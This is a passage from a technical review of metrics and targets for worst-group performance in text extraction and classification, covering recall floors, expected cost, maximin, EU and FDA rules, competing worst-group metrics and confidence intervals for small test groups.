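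- **A cap on the gap:** minimise $\sum_k w_k m_k$ among systems whose best and worst categories differ by no more than a set amount.

The table applies them to the systems already described, including System C, which recalled 80% of the items in every category. It also gives pooled recall for comparison.

| Target | Judgement it requires | Choice among A, B and C | Choice between P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
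| Highest pooled recall | None | A | P |
| Lowest expected cost, with a serious miss at 50 and others at 1 | A cost for every kind of miss | B | P |
| Highest worst-group recall | A list of groups | B and C tie | Q |
| At least 80% recall on serious reactions, then highest pooled recall | Which categories to name, and a minimum for each | B | P |
| A gap of at most 13 points, then highest pooled recall | A list of groups, and a maximum gap | C | Q |

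Expected cost and the floor agree here, but that depends on the numbers. A floor of 85% would rule out A, B and C, and a floor of 95% would also rule out P and Q.

Another practical weakness of the worst-group score is that one badly defined category can make it useless for choosing a system. In the aviation results, the ill-defined "contributing factors" category kept SmolLM2's worst-group recall at 0% under all four prompts, so the score was the same for all of them even though their results on events and phases of flight differed widely.

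### Costs or floors

Minimising expected cost is the most direct answer to the argument about harm, if somebody can supply the costs. For example, a system might have to decide whether a passage reports a serious reaction, where a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. An ordinary classifier reports a reaction when its estimated probability is above 1/2. The cost-sensitive rule in *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with very unequal classes, lowers that cut-off to 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. The review notes that the developer has to know the costs, and that the method gives no explicit control over how often the system makes the more serious error. A developer who sets the cost of a miss at 50 may still not know whether the system will find 70% of serious reactions or 95%.

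With a floor, the developer chooses that percentage directly. Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis testing limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes the two-class version, in which the prioritised error must stay below a chosen level, such as 5%. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the version for more classes, in which the developer minimises a weighted sum of the classes' error rates and sets an upper limit on the error rate of each class that needs protection.

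Floors and costs are closely related. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses the connection to solve the problem with several classes. In the notation above, the method adds a penalty $\lambda_k$ for each category in the set *S* that has a floor:

$$\sum_k w_k m_k+\sum_{k\in S}\lambda_k\,(m_k-u_k)$$

For fixed penalties, this is an ordinary cost-sensitive problem in which a miss in a protected category counts for more. The solver raises $\lambda_k$ until the category reaches its floor, and leaves it at zero if the category would reach the floor without a penalty. Whoever sets a floor that requires a penalty therefore also sets the extra weight on misses in that category, perhaps without knowing it.

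Developers can calculate this trade-off and decide whether they accept it. Moving from System A to System B means missing 4.5 more symptoms for each additional serious reaction found. Suppose that finding a ninth serious reaction would mean missing another 60 symptoms. A developer who set a floor of 90% would have to accept that trade-off. If they believe a serious reaction matters 50 times as much as a symptom, they should lower the floor or look for a better system.

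If serious reactions become rarer, minimising expected cost will usually shift effort towards other categories, while a floor does not change. A floor is therefore safer when the category's frequency is uncertain, but wasteful when the category really has almost disappeared.

The recall floor should be chosen by considering how many missed cases it would allow, rather than by defaulting to a round figure such as 90%. If an organisation processes 200,000 items a year and 1% of them are serious reactions, it would miss up to 400 of those reactions under an 80% floor and up to 200 under a 90% floor. Whether 200 is tolerable depends on how many of them a person would catch later. The recall of the staff who now read the messages is a sensible reference point, if anyone has measured it.

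### What a floor can and cannot guarantee

A system that just reaches its floor on the development data may well fall below it in use. *Imbalanced classification* reports that, with tuning by hand, the true error rate has a considerable chance of exceeding the chosen limit even if the rate on the sample equals it. The review describes a remedy, the Neyman–Pearson "umbrella algorithm", which works with any classifier that gives each item a score. The developer holds back some true items of the protected category, ranks them by score, and picks a cut-off from the ranking that leaves a safety margin.

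The most lenient cut-off available from the ranking is the lowest score among the *n* held-back items. True recall at that cut-off is below 95% only if all *n* items score above the bottom 5% of the category, which has a probability of $0.95^n$. To keep this probability under 5%, the developer needs at least 59 items.

Rare categories often have too few items to guarantee a high floor. The rarest label in the patient messages has 26 annotations. If a developer held them all back for testing, leaving none for training, the highest floor they could guarantee with 95% confidence would be about 89%. With ten items, it would be about 74%. These figures assume that future messages resemble the held-back ones.

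Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, shows that the difficulty goes beyond careless tuning. A learning method that approaches the best possible classifier as its data grow cannot guarantee that it meets the limit on any finite sample. Huang also finds that one standard method misses the required accuracy on average, because evaluating the classifier on the data used to fit it gives too favourable a result. The paper's refined procedures correct for this, and the user can ask for the required accuracy either on average or with high probability. For a safety-critical category, the high-probability version seems better, since an organisation usually deploys one system and gets no benefit from the average over systems it might have trained.

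When every item gets exactly one label, a classifier that labels everything a serious reaction gets all the other classes wrong, which lowers its average accuracy. But an extraction system can add a "serious reaction" record without removing any other record. Requiring only a minimum recall would therefore reward indiscriminate flagging, like the contract system's treatment of Non-Disparagement clauses. The target for an extraction system should also include a minimum precision or a limit on the number of false alarms that staff have to review.

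A floor also reduces recall to pass or fail. A system with 79% recall on serious reactions fails an 80% floor however good it is otherwise, and one with 81% gets no credit for improving to 95%. The simplest fix is to keep the floor as a condition for deployment and choose among the systems that pass by expected cost instead of pooled recall. Even rough cost estimates would reward improvement above the floor.

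### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Choosing the system that performs best on its worst group follows the maximin rule from decision theory, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls gave the rule its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it would make the position of the worst-off as good as possible.

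The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin bases every decision on the worst possible outcome, however improbable. In one example, a person can keep a tedious, badly paid job in New York or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York. Harsanyi concluded that people should weight outcomes by their probability and choose the option with the highest expected utility, which corresponds to the lowest expected cost in the comparison of P and Q.

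The objection is strong in extraction, where the developer normally has at least a rough estimate of how often each category occurs. Rawls also did not intend maximin for decisions this small, and in 1974 he gave a doctor's treatment of patients as an example of where it does not apply. The categories in an extraction scheme are also not people, and a lower score for "appointment requests" than for "symptoms" makes patients worse off only when a miss leads to harm. The Rawlsian argument applies better to groups such as Spanish-speaking patients, who can be badly served as a group.

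A more practical argument for the worst-group score is that the mix of items can change. If a system's miss rate in each category stays the same, its overall miss rate cannot exceed the rate in its worst category, whatever the mix. Q would therefore keep at least 84% pooled recall in any hospital, while P could in principle fall to 80%. If serious reactions stay at 1% of items, Q overtakes P on pooled recall once appointment requests rise from 5% to about 10%. For Q to overtake P on expected cost, appointment requests would have to exceed 36%. Uncertainty about the mix is therefore a decent reason to look at the worst group, but it does not remove the need to consider harm.

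### Levelling down

A cap on the gap between groups also has a flaw, because a system can meet it by performing worse on the better-served groups. System C closes the gap completely, yet it is no better than System B in any category and worse in two. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then blinding the sighted would be an improvement in at least one respect, even though it would help nobody.

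Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods level down by default when they enforce strict equality between groups. They instead propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum acceptable rate for every group. Lowering one group's rate does not directly help another group reach its minimum.

They demonstrate the difference on the Adult dataset, where a model predicts from census records whether a person has a high income. By giving each group its own cut-off after training, and varying the cut-offs, they obtain classifiers with different combinations of accuracy and fairness. In one demonstration, they trade accuracy against the lowest selection rate of any group, and this ends up equalising the rates without levelling down. Because the evidence comes from yes-or-no predictions on a table of personal attributes,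 it shows that the method is possible but not how much it would reduce accuracy in extraction.

One reply in defence of equality is that people can legitimately complain about a gap even when everyone is above the minimum. Suppose a hospital sets a floor of 85%, and its system finds 99% of the serious reactions that English speakers report and 90% of those that Spanish speakers report. Both groups are above the floor, but Spanish speakers could still reasonably object that their reactions are ten times as likely to be missed. This reply works for groups of people but has no obvious counterpart for categories such as "symptoms" and "dose changes".

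Another reply is that a gap is evidence of a fixable problem. High recall in English shows that finding such reactions is possible, so much lower recall in Spanish suggests that more data or a better model could fix the problem. That is a good reason to measure and investigate gaps, but not to reward a developer for closing them by any available means. Requiring that no group's score fall unless another group's rises would prevent the worst abuse.

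That condition also separates levelling down from an ordinary trade-off. Moving from System B to System C is levelling down because it helps no one, while moving from A to B is a trade-off because it helps someone, though people may disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

### What general rules require

The main general rules on AI are much clearer in requiring developers to disclose performance by group than in requiring any particular level of performance. In these rules, "group" mostly means a group of people, not a category of information.

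The accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for listed sensitive uses and certain safety components of regulated products. Many extraction tools probably fall outside this class. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that a system meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component. A tool that only saves a company's lawyers time is unlikely to qualify, while one whose stated purpose is to catch dangerous drug reactions is more likely to.

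For systems that do qualify, the disclosure duties are fairly specific. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must give the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. "When appropriate", they must also give performance for specific persons or groups of persons on whom the developer intends the system to be used. *Annex IV* requires technical documentation that covers:

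- the accuracy for such groups alongside the overall figure;
- the trade-offs that the developer made to meet the Act's requirements;
- why the chosen metrics suit the system.

A developer who reported only pooled recall for System A would struggle to justify that choice. But neither text expressly requires a score for each category of extracted information, so a developer could report results for men, women and every age group without revealing that the system misses 60% of serious reactions.

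The duty to reach a certain level of performance is much vaguer. *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number and no rule about groups. *Article 9* comes closer to setting a minimum. Developers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. If a developer identifies missed serious reactions as a hazard, good performance on symptoms cannot make up for an unacceptable risk from those misses. The developer still chooses the threshold, but it must suit the system's purpose.

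These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Developers who follow such standards are presumed to comply, so a future standard on accuracy could give "appropriate" a more definite meaning.

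Scoring by group can raise a legal problem because the developer needs sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The European Union's amending regulation widens an existing permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission now also covers users of high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

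In the United States, the closest general guidance covers medical devices, so it applies to an extraction system only if the system counts as one. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns that results for the whole population can mask poor performance in a subgroup. It recommends that manufacturers plan subgroup analyses in advance, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. "Disease variables" could include the severity of a condition, which brings the recommendation closer to covering a consequential category than the EU's wording on groups of persons.

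The FDA also recommends that manufacturers set clinically justified criteria for success before the study begins. In its section on performance validation, the FDA sets no minimum score for subgroups, and it asks for enough patients to support a statistical conclusion about a subgroup only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. But the FDA may treat poor results in a subgroup as a reason to narrow the device's intended population.

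None of this is legally binding. The document is a draft from January 2025, and even a final version would only make recommendations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

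## Which metrics report worst-group performance?

Researchers report worst-group performance with at least nine metrics, and two of them can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Most of the metrics come from classification research and must be adapted for extraction. For an extraction system, the most useful minimum to report is a table of precision, recall and counts for each category, because readers can calculate most single-number metrics from it.

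### Nine metrics and their blind spots

In this section, $a_g$ is the accuracy on group *g*, $a_{g,y}$ is the accuracy on the items in that group whose true label is *y*, $a_y$ is the accuracy on all items with that label, and *K* is the number of groups. In a yes-or-no task, *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. As before, $L_g(\theta)$ is the loss on group *g* and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data.

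| Metric | Formula | Use | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy over groups | $\min_g a_g$ | Checking that every group reaches some level | If most items in a group have the same label, failure on the other label barely lowers the score |
| Minimum over group-and-label cells | $\min_{g,y} a_{g,y}$ | Finding which kind of error affects which group | Can rise at the expense of the same group's other label |
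| Minimum balanced accuracy | $\min_g \tfrac12(a_{g,1}+a_{g,0})$ | Comparing groups without rewarding a system just for saying yes more or less often | Gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, whatever harm they do |
| Worst-class accuracy | $\min_y a_y$ | Needs only the true labels, no other information about groups | Shows no differences between languages, clinics or populations |
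| Gap | $\max_g a_g-\min_g a_g$, or the average minus $\min_g a_g$ | Detecting unequal service | Shrinks when the best group gets worse |
| Low percentile | For example, the 10th percentile of $a_1,\dots,a_K$ | Data with many small groups, such as individual users | Ignores how bad the groups below the percentile are |
| Mean of the worst quarter (CVaR at 25%) | Mean of the $\max(1,\lfloor K/4\rfloor)$ lowest $a_g$ | Depending less on a single group | Can rise while the worst group declines |
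| Average reweighted to training shares | $\sum_g \alpha_g a_g$ | Giving a realistic average when the test set has an artificial mix | Small groups hardly count |
| Excess loss | $\max_g\,[L_g(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L_g(\theta')]$ | Separating avoidable failures from hard material | Nobody knows the best achievable loss exactly |

A low percentile and the mean of the worst quarter of groups (a form of conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a term from finance) can differ widely on the same data. Suppose nine of 100 clinics have a recall of 0% and the other 91 have 90%. The minimum is 0%, the 10th percentile is 90%, and the mean of the worst quarter is 57.6%. With fewer than eight groups, the worst quarter is a single group, so its mean equals the minimum.

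The reweighted average is a sensible average to report alongside a worst-group metric, but it does not measure worst-group performance itself. Suppose the training data are 95% English and 5% Spanish, the test set is split evenly between the two, and accuracy is 98% in English and 60% in Spanish. The plain test average is 79%, while the reweighted average is 96.1%. Users would experience 96.1% accuracy overall if the language mix in use matched the training data.

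Excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the best achievable loss, is useful when some groups are harder than others for reasons no system can overcome. Suppose a system has a loss of 0.9 on badly scanned documents, where the best achievable is 0.8, and 0.5 on Spanish messages, where the best is 0.1. The excess loss is 0.1 on the scans and 0.4 on the Spanish messages, so the Spanish messages offer more room for improvement. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which proposes a way to train for rare groups without labelling them, uses a version of this idea to measure how pessimistic a trained model is. The metric doesn't help with groups whose examples all share one true label, because a model that always gives that label has zero loss on the group, which makes the excess loss equal to the loss.

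The names of these metrics are not consistent either. "Worst-group accuracy" often means the minimum over cells, as in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the minimum over four cells for each attribute separately, then averages these minimums over the attributes. If the worst cell is 60% when the data are split by sex and 80% when they are split by age, the average is 70%, but a reader might expect the figure to be 60%.

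### Two systems in opposite orders

Suppose two systems flag patient messages that report a serious reaction. The test set has 1,000 English and 1,000 Spanish messages, and 100 in each language report such a reaction.

| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| English reactions flagged (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| English false alarms (of 900) | 90 | 135 |
| Spanish reactions flagged (of 100) | 60 | 72 |
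| Spanish false alarms (of 900) | 36 | 216 |
| **Minimum accuracy over languages** | **90.0%** | **75.6%** |
| **Minimum over language-and-label cells** | **60.0%** | **72.0%** |
| **Minimum balanced accuracy** | **78.0%** | **74.0%** |
| **Worst-class accuracy** | **75.0%** | **80.5%** |
| **Lowest precision in either language** | **50.0%** | **25.0%** |

D scores better than E on minimum accuracy, minimum balanced accuracy and precision, but worse on the minimum over cells and worst-class accuracy. Minimum accuracy is particularly misleading here because D's accuracy is lowest on English, even though D misses 40% of the Spanish reactions. Nine in ten messages report no reaction, so accuracy mostly reflects how rarely D raises a false alarm.

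E finds 12 more reactions than D but raises 225 more false alarms, so it is the better system only if missing a reaction is more than about 19 times as bad as handling a false alarm. None of the metrics in the table includes that judgement.

### The same conflict in real results

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a similar conflict when they tested rewritten instructions for the language model Gemma 3 12B. One task was to decide whether comments from the CivilComments dataset are toxic. The dataset records which of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black, each comment mentions. WILDS, a widely used collection of benchmarks, scores models on this dataset by their lowest accuracy across 16 cells, one for each combination of identity and label.

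With the original instruction, accuracy was lowest in the cell of non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 53.0%. One rewritten instruction raised accuracy in that cell by 22 points but cut recall on toxic comments that mention Black people from 82.4% to 60.8%, so balanced accuracy for this identity only moved from 67.7% to 67.9%. Across the 36 instructions in the comparison, the WILDS score tended to be higher when the model answered "toxic" less often, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between the score and the share of comments called toxic.

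Balanced accuracy prevents this kind of gain, but taking its minimum over groups creates another problem. Marchenko and Somov also tested toxicity detection in six languages. The table shows balanced accuracy under the original instruction and two rewrites from the same optimisation method:

| | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 72.1% | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| German | 77.7% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
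| Arabic | 79.9% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Hindi | 81.9% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| English | 92.1% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| Russian | 97.2% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| **Minimum** | **72.1%** | **74.5%** | **75.5%** |
| **Mean of the lowest two** | **74.9%** | **76.4%** | **76.1%** |

Rewrite 2 has the higher minimum, but Rewrite 1 does more for Amharic, the initially worst group. Amharic improved so much that German became the worst language, so further gains in Amharic no longer raised the minimum. Rewrite 1 also has a slightly higher mean over the two lowest-scoring languages. These differences are small enough that sampling noise matters, but the arithmetic would be the same for larger ones. A developer who wants to help a particular group should therefore report that group's score alongside the minimum.

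Balanced accuracy also combines changes that a user might want to see separately. Under Rewrite 1, recall on toxic Amharic comments rose from 59.9% to 85.0%, while the share of harmless Amharic comments wrongly called toxic rose from 15.7% to 28.6%.

Averaging over the worst quarter of groups can produce a metric close to the ordinary average it is meant to supplement. On CivilComments, Marchenko and Somov found that this metric and similar smoothed versions of the minimum ranked instructions almost exactly as the mean over all groups did, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Their correlation with the minimum was only 0.60 to 0.69.

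### How the choice of groups sets the result

Splitting groups further can lower the worst-group score of an unchanged system, as the earlier example of English and Spanish reactions showed. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* found the same effect in real results in 2023. It scored eight training methods on the usual 16 CivilComments groups, then added a group for every combination of two identities and a label, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. With 28 pairs of identities and two labels, this added 56 groups, for a total of 72.

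| Training method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| LfF (learns from a deliberately biased model's failures) | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| JTT (trains again with extra weight on earlier errors) | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting by label | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO (one of two versions) | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% |

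The scores of all eight methods fell, by 3.7 to 8.9 points. No score could have risen, because the longer list still included the original 16 groups, and adding groups can't raise the minimum. The ranking also changed. JTT dropped from second to fifth, and LfF went from slightly above average-loss training to slightly below it. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same list of groups.

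Different lists of groups can also point to different problems. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, by label and the presence of negation words. Marchenko and Somov divided the same dataset by genre and found that performance was worst on the "verbatim" genre for every instruction they tried. A developer with only the first list might look for shortcuts based on negation words, while one with only the second might collect more "verbatim" text.

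One alternative is to search for the worst group instead of listing groups in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the worst average loss over all subpopulations above a chosen size. In simplified notation, if $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is the set of subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, the metric is

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{loss}]$$

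This removes the list, but someone still has to choose the minimum size and the features that can define a subpopulation. An unrestricted search may just collect the mislabelled items. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* raises this objection to training methods that give extra weight to any high-loss examples, and it considers only groups that simple features can identify.

A fixed list of groups also doesn't show when the cases within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested image classifiers after changing the make-up of their minority groups, for example by altering the mix of bird species. One competing method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after such a change. The same could happen with "serious reactions"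 if most of the test cases are rashes and most later cases are liver failures.

### Worst-group accuracy against precision

The broadest evidence on conflicts between these metrics comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. They trained more than 10,000 classifiers, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, online text and clinical notes.

They found that worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on data with equally sized groups, which they call adjusted accuracy. But it had a strong negative linear relationship with worst-case precision on the datasets they plotted. They point out that worst-group accuracy is essentially the lowest recall over groups, so a system can score high despite many false alarms. For example, system E flags more messages than system D, which raises the lowest recall from 60% to 72% but cuts the lowest precision from 50%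 to 25%.

This correlation across many models does not prove that every gain in worst-group accuracy lowers precision. A model that separates the labels better can improve both. The correlation is still a good reason not to select a system on worst-group accuracy alone, especially in medicine, where Yang and colleagues consider low precision alarming.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) later found the same positive relationship between adjusted accuracy and worst-group accuracy. It also found that the gap between the best and worst groups shrank as adjusted accuracy rose, and concluded that these three metrics have no explicit trade-off. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' result on precision, because all three metrics are based on accuracy within groups.

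Yang and colleagues also tested worst-class accuracy as a rule for when to stop training. On average across six datasets, stopping at the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available, compared with 1.8 points below when stopping at the best worst-class accuracy. For predicting deaths from clinical notes, the losses were 19.9 and 0.1 points, respectively. This is encouraging for developers who know the labels but not patients' ethnicity or language.

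However, Marchenko and Somov give a reason to be cautious about treating higher worst-class accuracy as evidence of improvement. On CivilComments, worst-class accuracy rose significantly for 14 of their 36 instructions, but balanced accuracy on the whole test set did not rise significantly for any of them. The instructions had changed how readily the model labelled comments toxic without changing how well it told toxic comments from harmless ones.

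### What changes in extraction

If the groups are the true categories, as in most of this research, accuracy within a group is recall. Precision can't be calculated from these groups because a false positive has no true category. For example, System B's twelve false reports of serious reactions would not count against any of the three true categories. To calculate precision, the evaluator has to group the extracted records by the category the system assigned.

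The lowest recall and the lowest precision may belong to different categories. Among the eight clause types in the earlier table of Tekin's contract results, Source Code Escrow had the lowest recall and Non-Disparagement had the lowest precision. False positives are easier to assign to groups such as clinics or languages, because each one occurs in a document and can count against that document's group.

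Balanced accuracy needs true negatives, which extraction normally lacks. An evaluator can get them by asking a yes-or-no question about each document, such as whether a contract contains an uncapped liability clause. A system that flagged every contract would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, even though its recall would be 100%. But this score measures only whether the system flagged the right contracts, not whether it extracted the right words.

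Texts often belong to several groups at once. *EPPC-CARE* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) uses an expanded version of the Yale patient messages, with 5,516 annotated records in 867 messages, or more than six per message. If an evaluator counted a message as correct only when every record was right, a message with six records, each independently 90% likely to be right, would be correct only 53% of the time. A misread sign-off could also count as a failure for the serious-reaction group if both appeared in the same message. Scoring each record separately avoids both problems.

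Groups of people can also overlap. Marchenko and Somov assigned each comment to one identity, even if it mentioned several. This keeps the groups separate, but a comment about Black Muslims then affects the score for either Black people or Muslims, not both. If the evaluator lets the groups overlap, their shares of the comments add up to more than 100%, and the overall score is no longer a weighted average of the group scores.

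Stricter matching of the supporting words can also change which category is worst. Suppose a system finds 90 of 100 dates and copies all 90 exactly. It also finds 95 of 100 obligations but copies only 60 exactly, because obligations are long and their boundaries are debatable. Obligations are then the worst category under exact matching, at 60%, but dates are the worst under partial matching, at 90%.

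F1 also depends on what has to match. In the *EPPC-CARE* results, the best pooled F1 was 86.3% when only the supporting words had to match, 70.7% when the label had to match too, and 64.4% for the full record of words, label and sub-label. All three figures allow partial matches on the words. The researchers report that their system kept its advantage in full-record F1 under other matching rules. This makes the ranking of systems more credible, but scores under different rules still aren't comparable.

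When labels form a hierarchy, a wrong parent label makes the whole record wrong, whichever sub-label the system picks. If a system gets the parent right for 70% of items and then picks the right sub-label for 90% of those, its recall on full records is 63%. Most of the errors start with the parents, but someone who saw only the final score might try to fix the sub-labels. It therefore helps to also report sub-label accuracy among records with the correct parent.

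Fodeh and colleagues warn in their STaR-DRO work that such errors compound from one level to the next. Where the errors start depends on the order of the steps. In *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), an earlier benchmark built on these messages, the system predicts labels first and then searches for words that support them, so a wrong label can lead to the wrong words. The EPPC-CARE system starts with the words, so a passage it misses may never get a label, although its second step can add missed passages.

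Passing the parent label down also has benefits. EPPC-CARE normally chooses only among sub-labels that are valid under the parent it has assigned. When one version could choose from all sub-labels, F1 on full records fell by 3.75 points.

*EPPC-CARE* also shows that average metrics can conflict in extraction itself. With Mistral-Small-24B, the new system beat both ordinary training and an older system on all four pooled F1 scores, but ordinary training had the highest macro-F1 on labels and the older system had the highest macro-F1 on full records. With the other five language models, the new system had the highest pooled F1 and macro-F1.

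### What a macro-average hides

A macro-average can still hide large differences between categories. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested models that sort prompts into seven kinds of unsafe content. This is classification of whole texts, not extraction. Llama Guard 3 is a ready-made safety model, and the researchers trained the two smaller models to imitate its 8B version. The table gives F1 by category:

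| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | MiniLM-L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.668 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.663 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.424 |
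| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.294 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.296 |
| **Macro-F1** | **1,176** | **0.556** | **0.545** | **0.503** | **0.499** |

Llama Guard 3 8B's macro-F1 of 0.556 averages category scores that range from 0.384 to 0.775. The smaller Llama Guard 3 model has nearly the same macro-F1, but is much worse on physical harm and much better on hate and defamation. Qwen2.5-0.5B and MiniLM-L6 differ by only 0.004 on macro-F1, but Qwen scores 0.125 higher on harmful advice and MiniLM scores 0.121 higher on self-harm. A service for people in crisis and a medical information service could therefore reasonably choose different models.

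Self-harm also had the fewest examples of any unsafe category in the smaller models' training data, about 1,300, but MiniLM did nearly as well on it as on any other category. Every model did poorly on the weakest categories, which Cruz Filho and colleagues take as a sign that the category definitions are at fault.

False alarms on harmless prompts don't affect these F1 scores, because every prompt in this part of the test was unsafe. In a separate test on 600 harmless prompts, a simple word-frequency model flagged 25.2% and Qwen flagged 3.8%. The word-frequency model had the higher macro-F1, at 0.529.

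### A minimum report for extraction

For each category, an evaluator should report at least the numbers of true items, extracted records and correct records, along with recall and precision. For serious reactions, System B's entry would show 10 true items, 20 extracted records, 8 correct records, 80% recall and 40% precision. Readers can use these figures to calculate the pooled and macro-averages, the lowest recall and precision, the gap, and the mean of the worst quarter. They can also apply their own weights to misses and false alarms.

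The number of test items in each category matters because a recall of 80% on ten items is much weaker evidence than 80% on 1,000. These counts also show which categories have no test items and therefore no score. The scheme in *EPPC-CARE* allows 52 combinations of label and sub-label, but only 48 occur in the test messages, so the lowest score among those 48 gives no information about the other four.

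The report also needs to state the matching rule and which parts of the record had to match. If the system serves different populations or reads different document types, the same table should be available for each, at least for the consequential categories.

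## How far can a reported worst-group score be trusted?

A worst-group score deserves less trust than an average from the same test, because it rests on fewer items and the group is chosen after the results are known. With ten test items, a recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores makes a system look worse than it is, and choosing the best of many candidate systems inflates the winner's score. In text classification, Marchenko and Somov found only four significant gains on a group that had initially scored worst, and none of the four carried over to another language model.

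### What a handful of test items can show

System A found 4 of 10 serious reactions and System B found 8. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the observed share plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For System B this runs from 55% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end. For a system that found all ten, it runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten items had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With $\hat p$ as the observed share, $n$ as the number of items and $z=1.96$, its limits are

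$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives about 17% to 69% for System A, 49% to 94% for System B, and 72% to 100% for a system that found all ten.

Both systems read the same ten reactions, so the comparison depends on the reactions that only one of them found, and the overlap between A and B doesn't settle which is better. Suppose B found everything A found, plus four more. If the systems were equally good, each of those four would be as likely to favour A as B, so the probability that all four would favour the same system is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. Even this most favourable case doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. To meet it, B would need to find at least six reactions that A missed, and miss none that A found.

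Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested common interval methods on simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test items, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did well even on small samples. For System B, the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is 48% to 94%, almost the same as Wilson's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the textbook formula fails in small groups because the estimated variance shrinks when the observed share is close to 0% or 100%, although the real uncertainty remains high.

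For a safety-critical category, the more useful question is often how many items it takes to show that recall exceeds some level. If the true recall is $r$ or lower, a system finds all of $n$ independent items with a probability of at most $r^n$. Ruling out a recall of 95% or lower at 95% confidence therefore takes 59 items without a miss, the same number as for the umbrella algorithm's cut-off, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. For 99% recall, the developer needs

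$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1$$

or 299 items. A single miss raises these numbers considerably, because the developer must then add the probability of exactly one miss, $n(1-r)r^{n-1}$.

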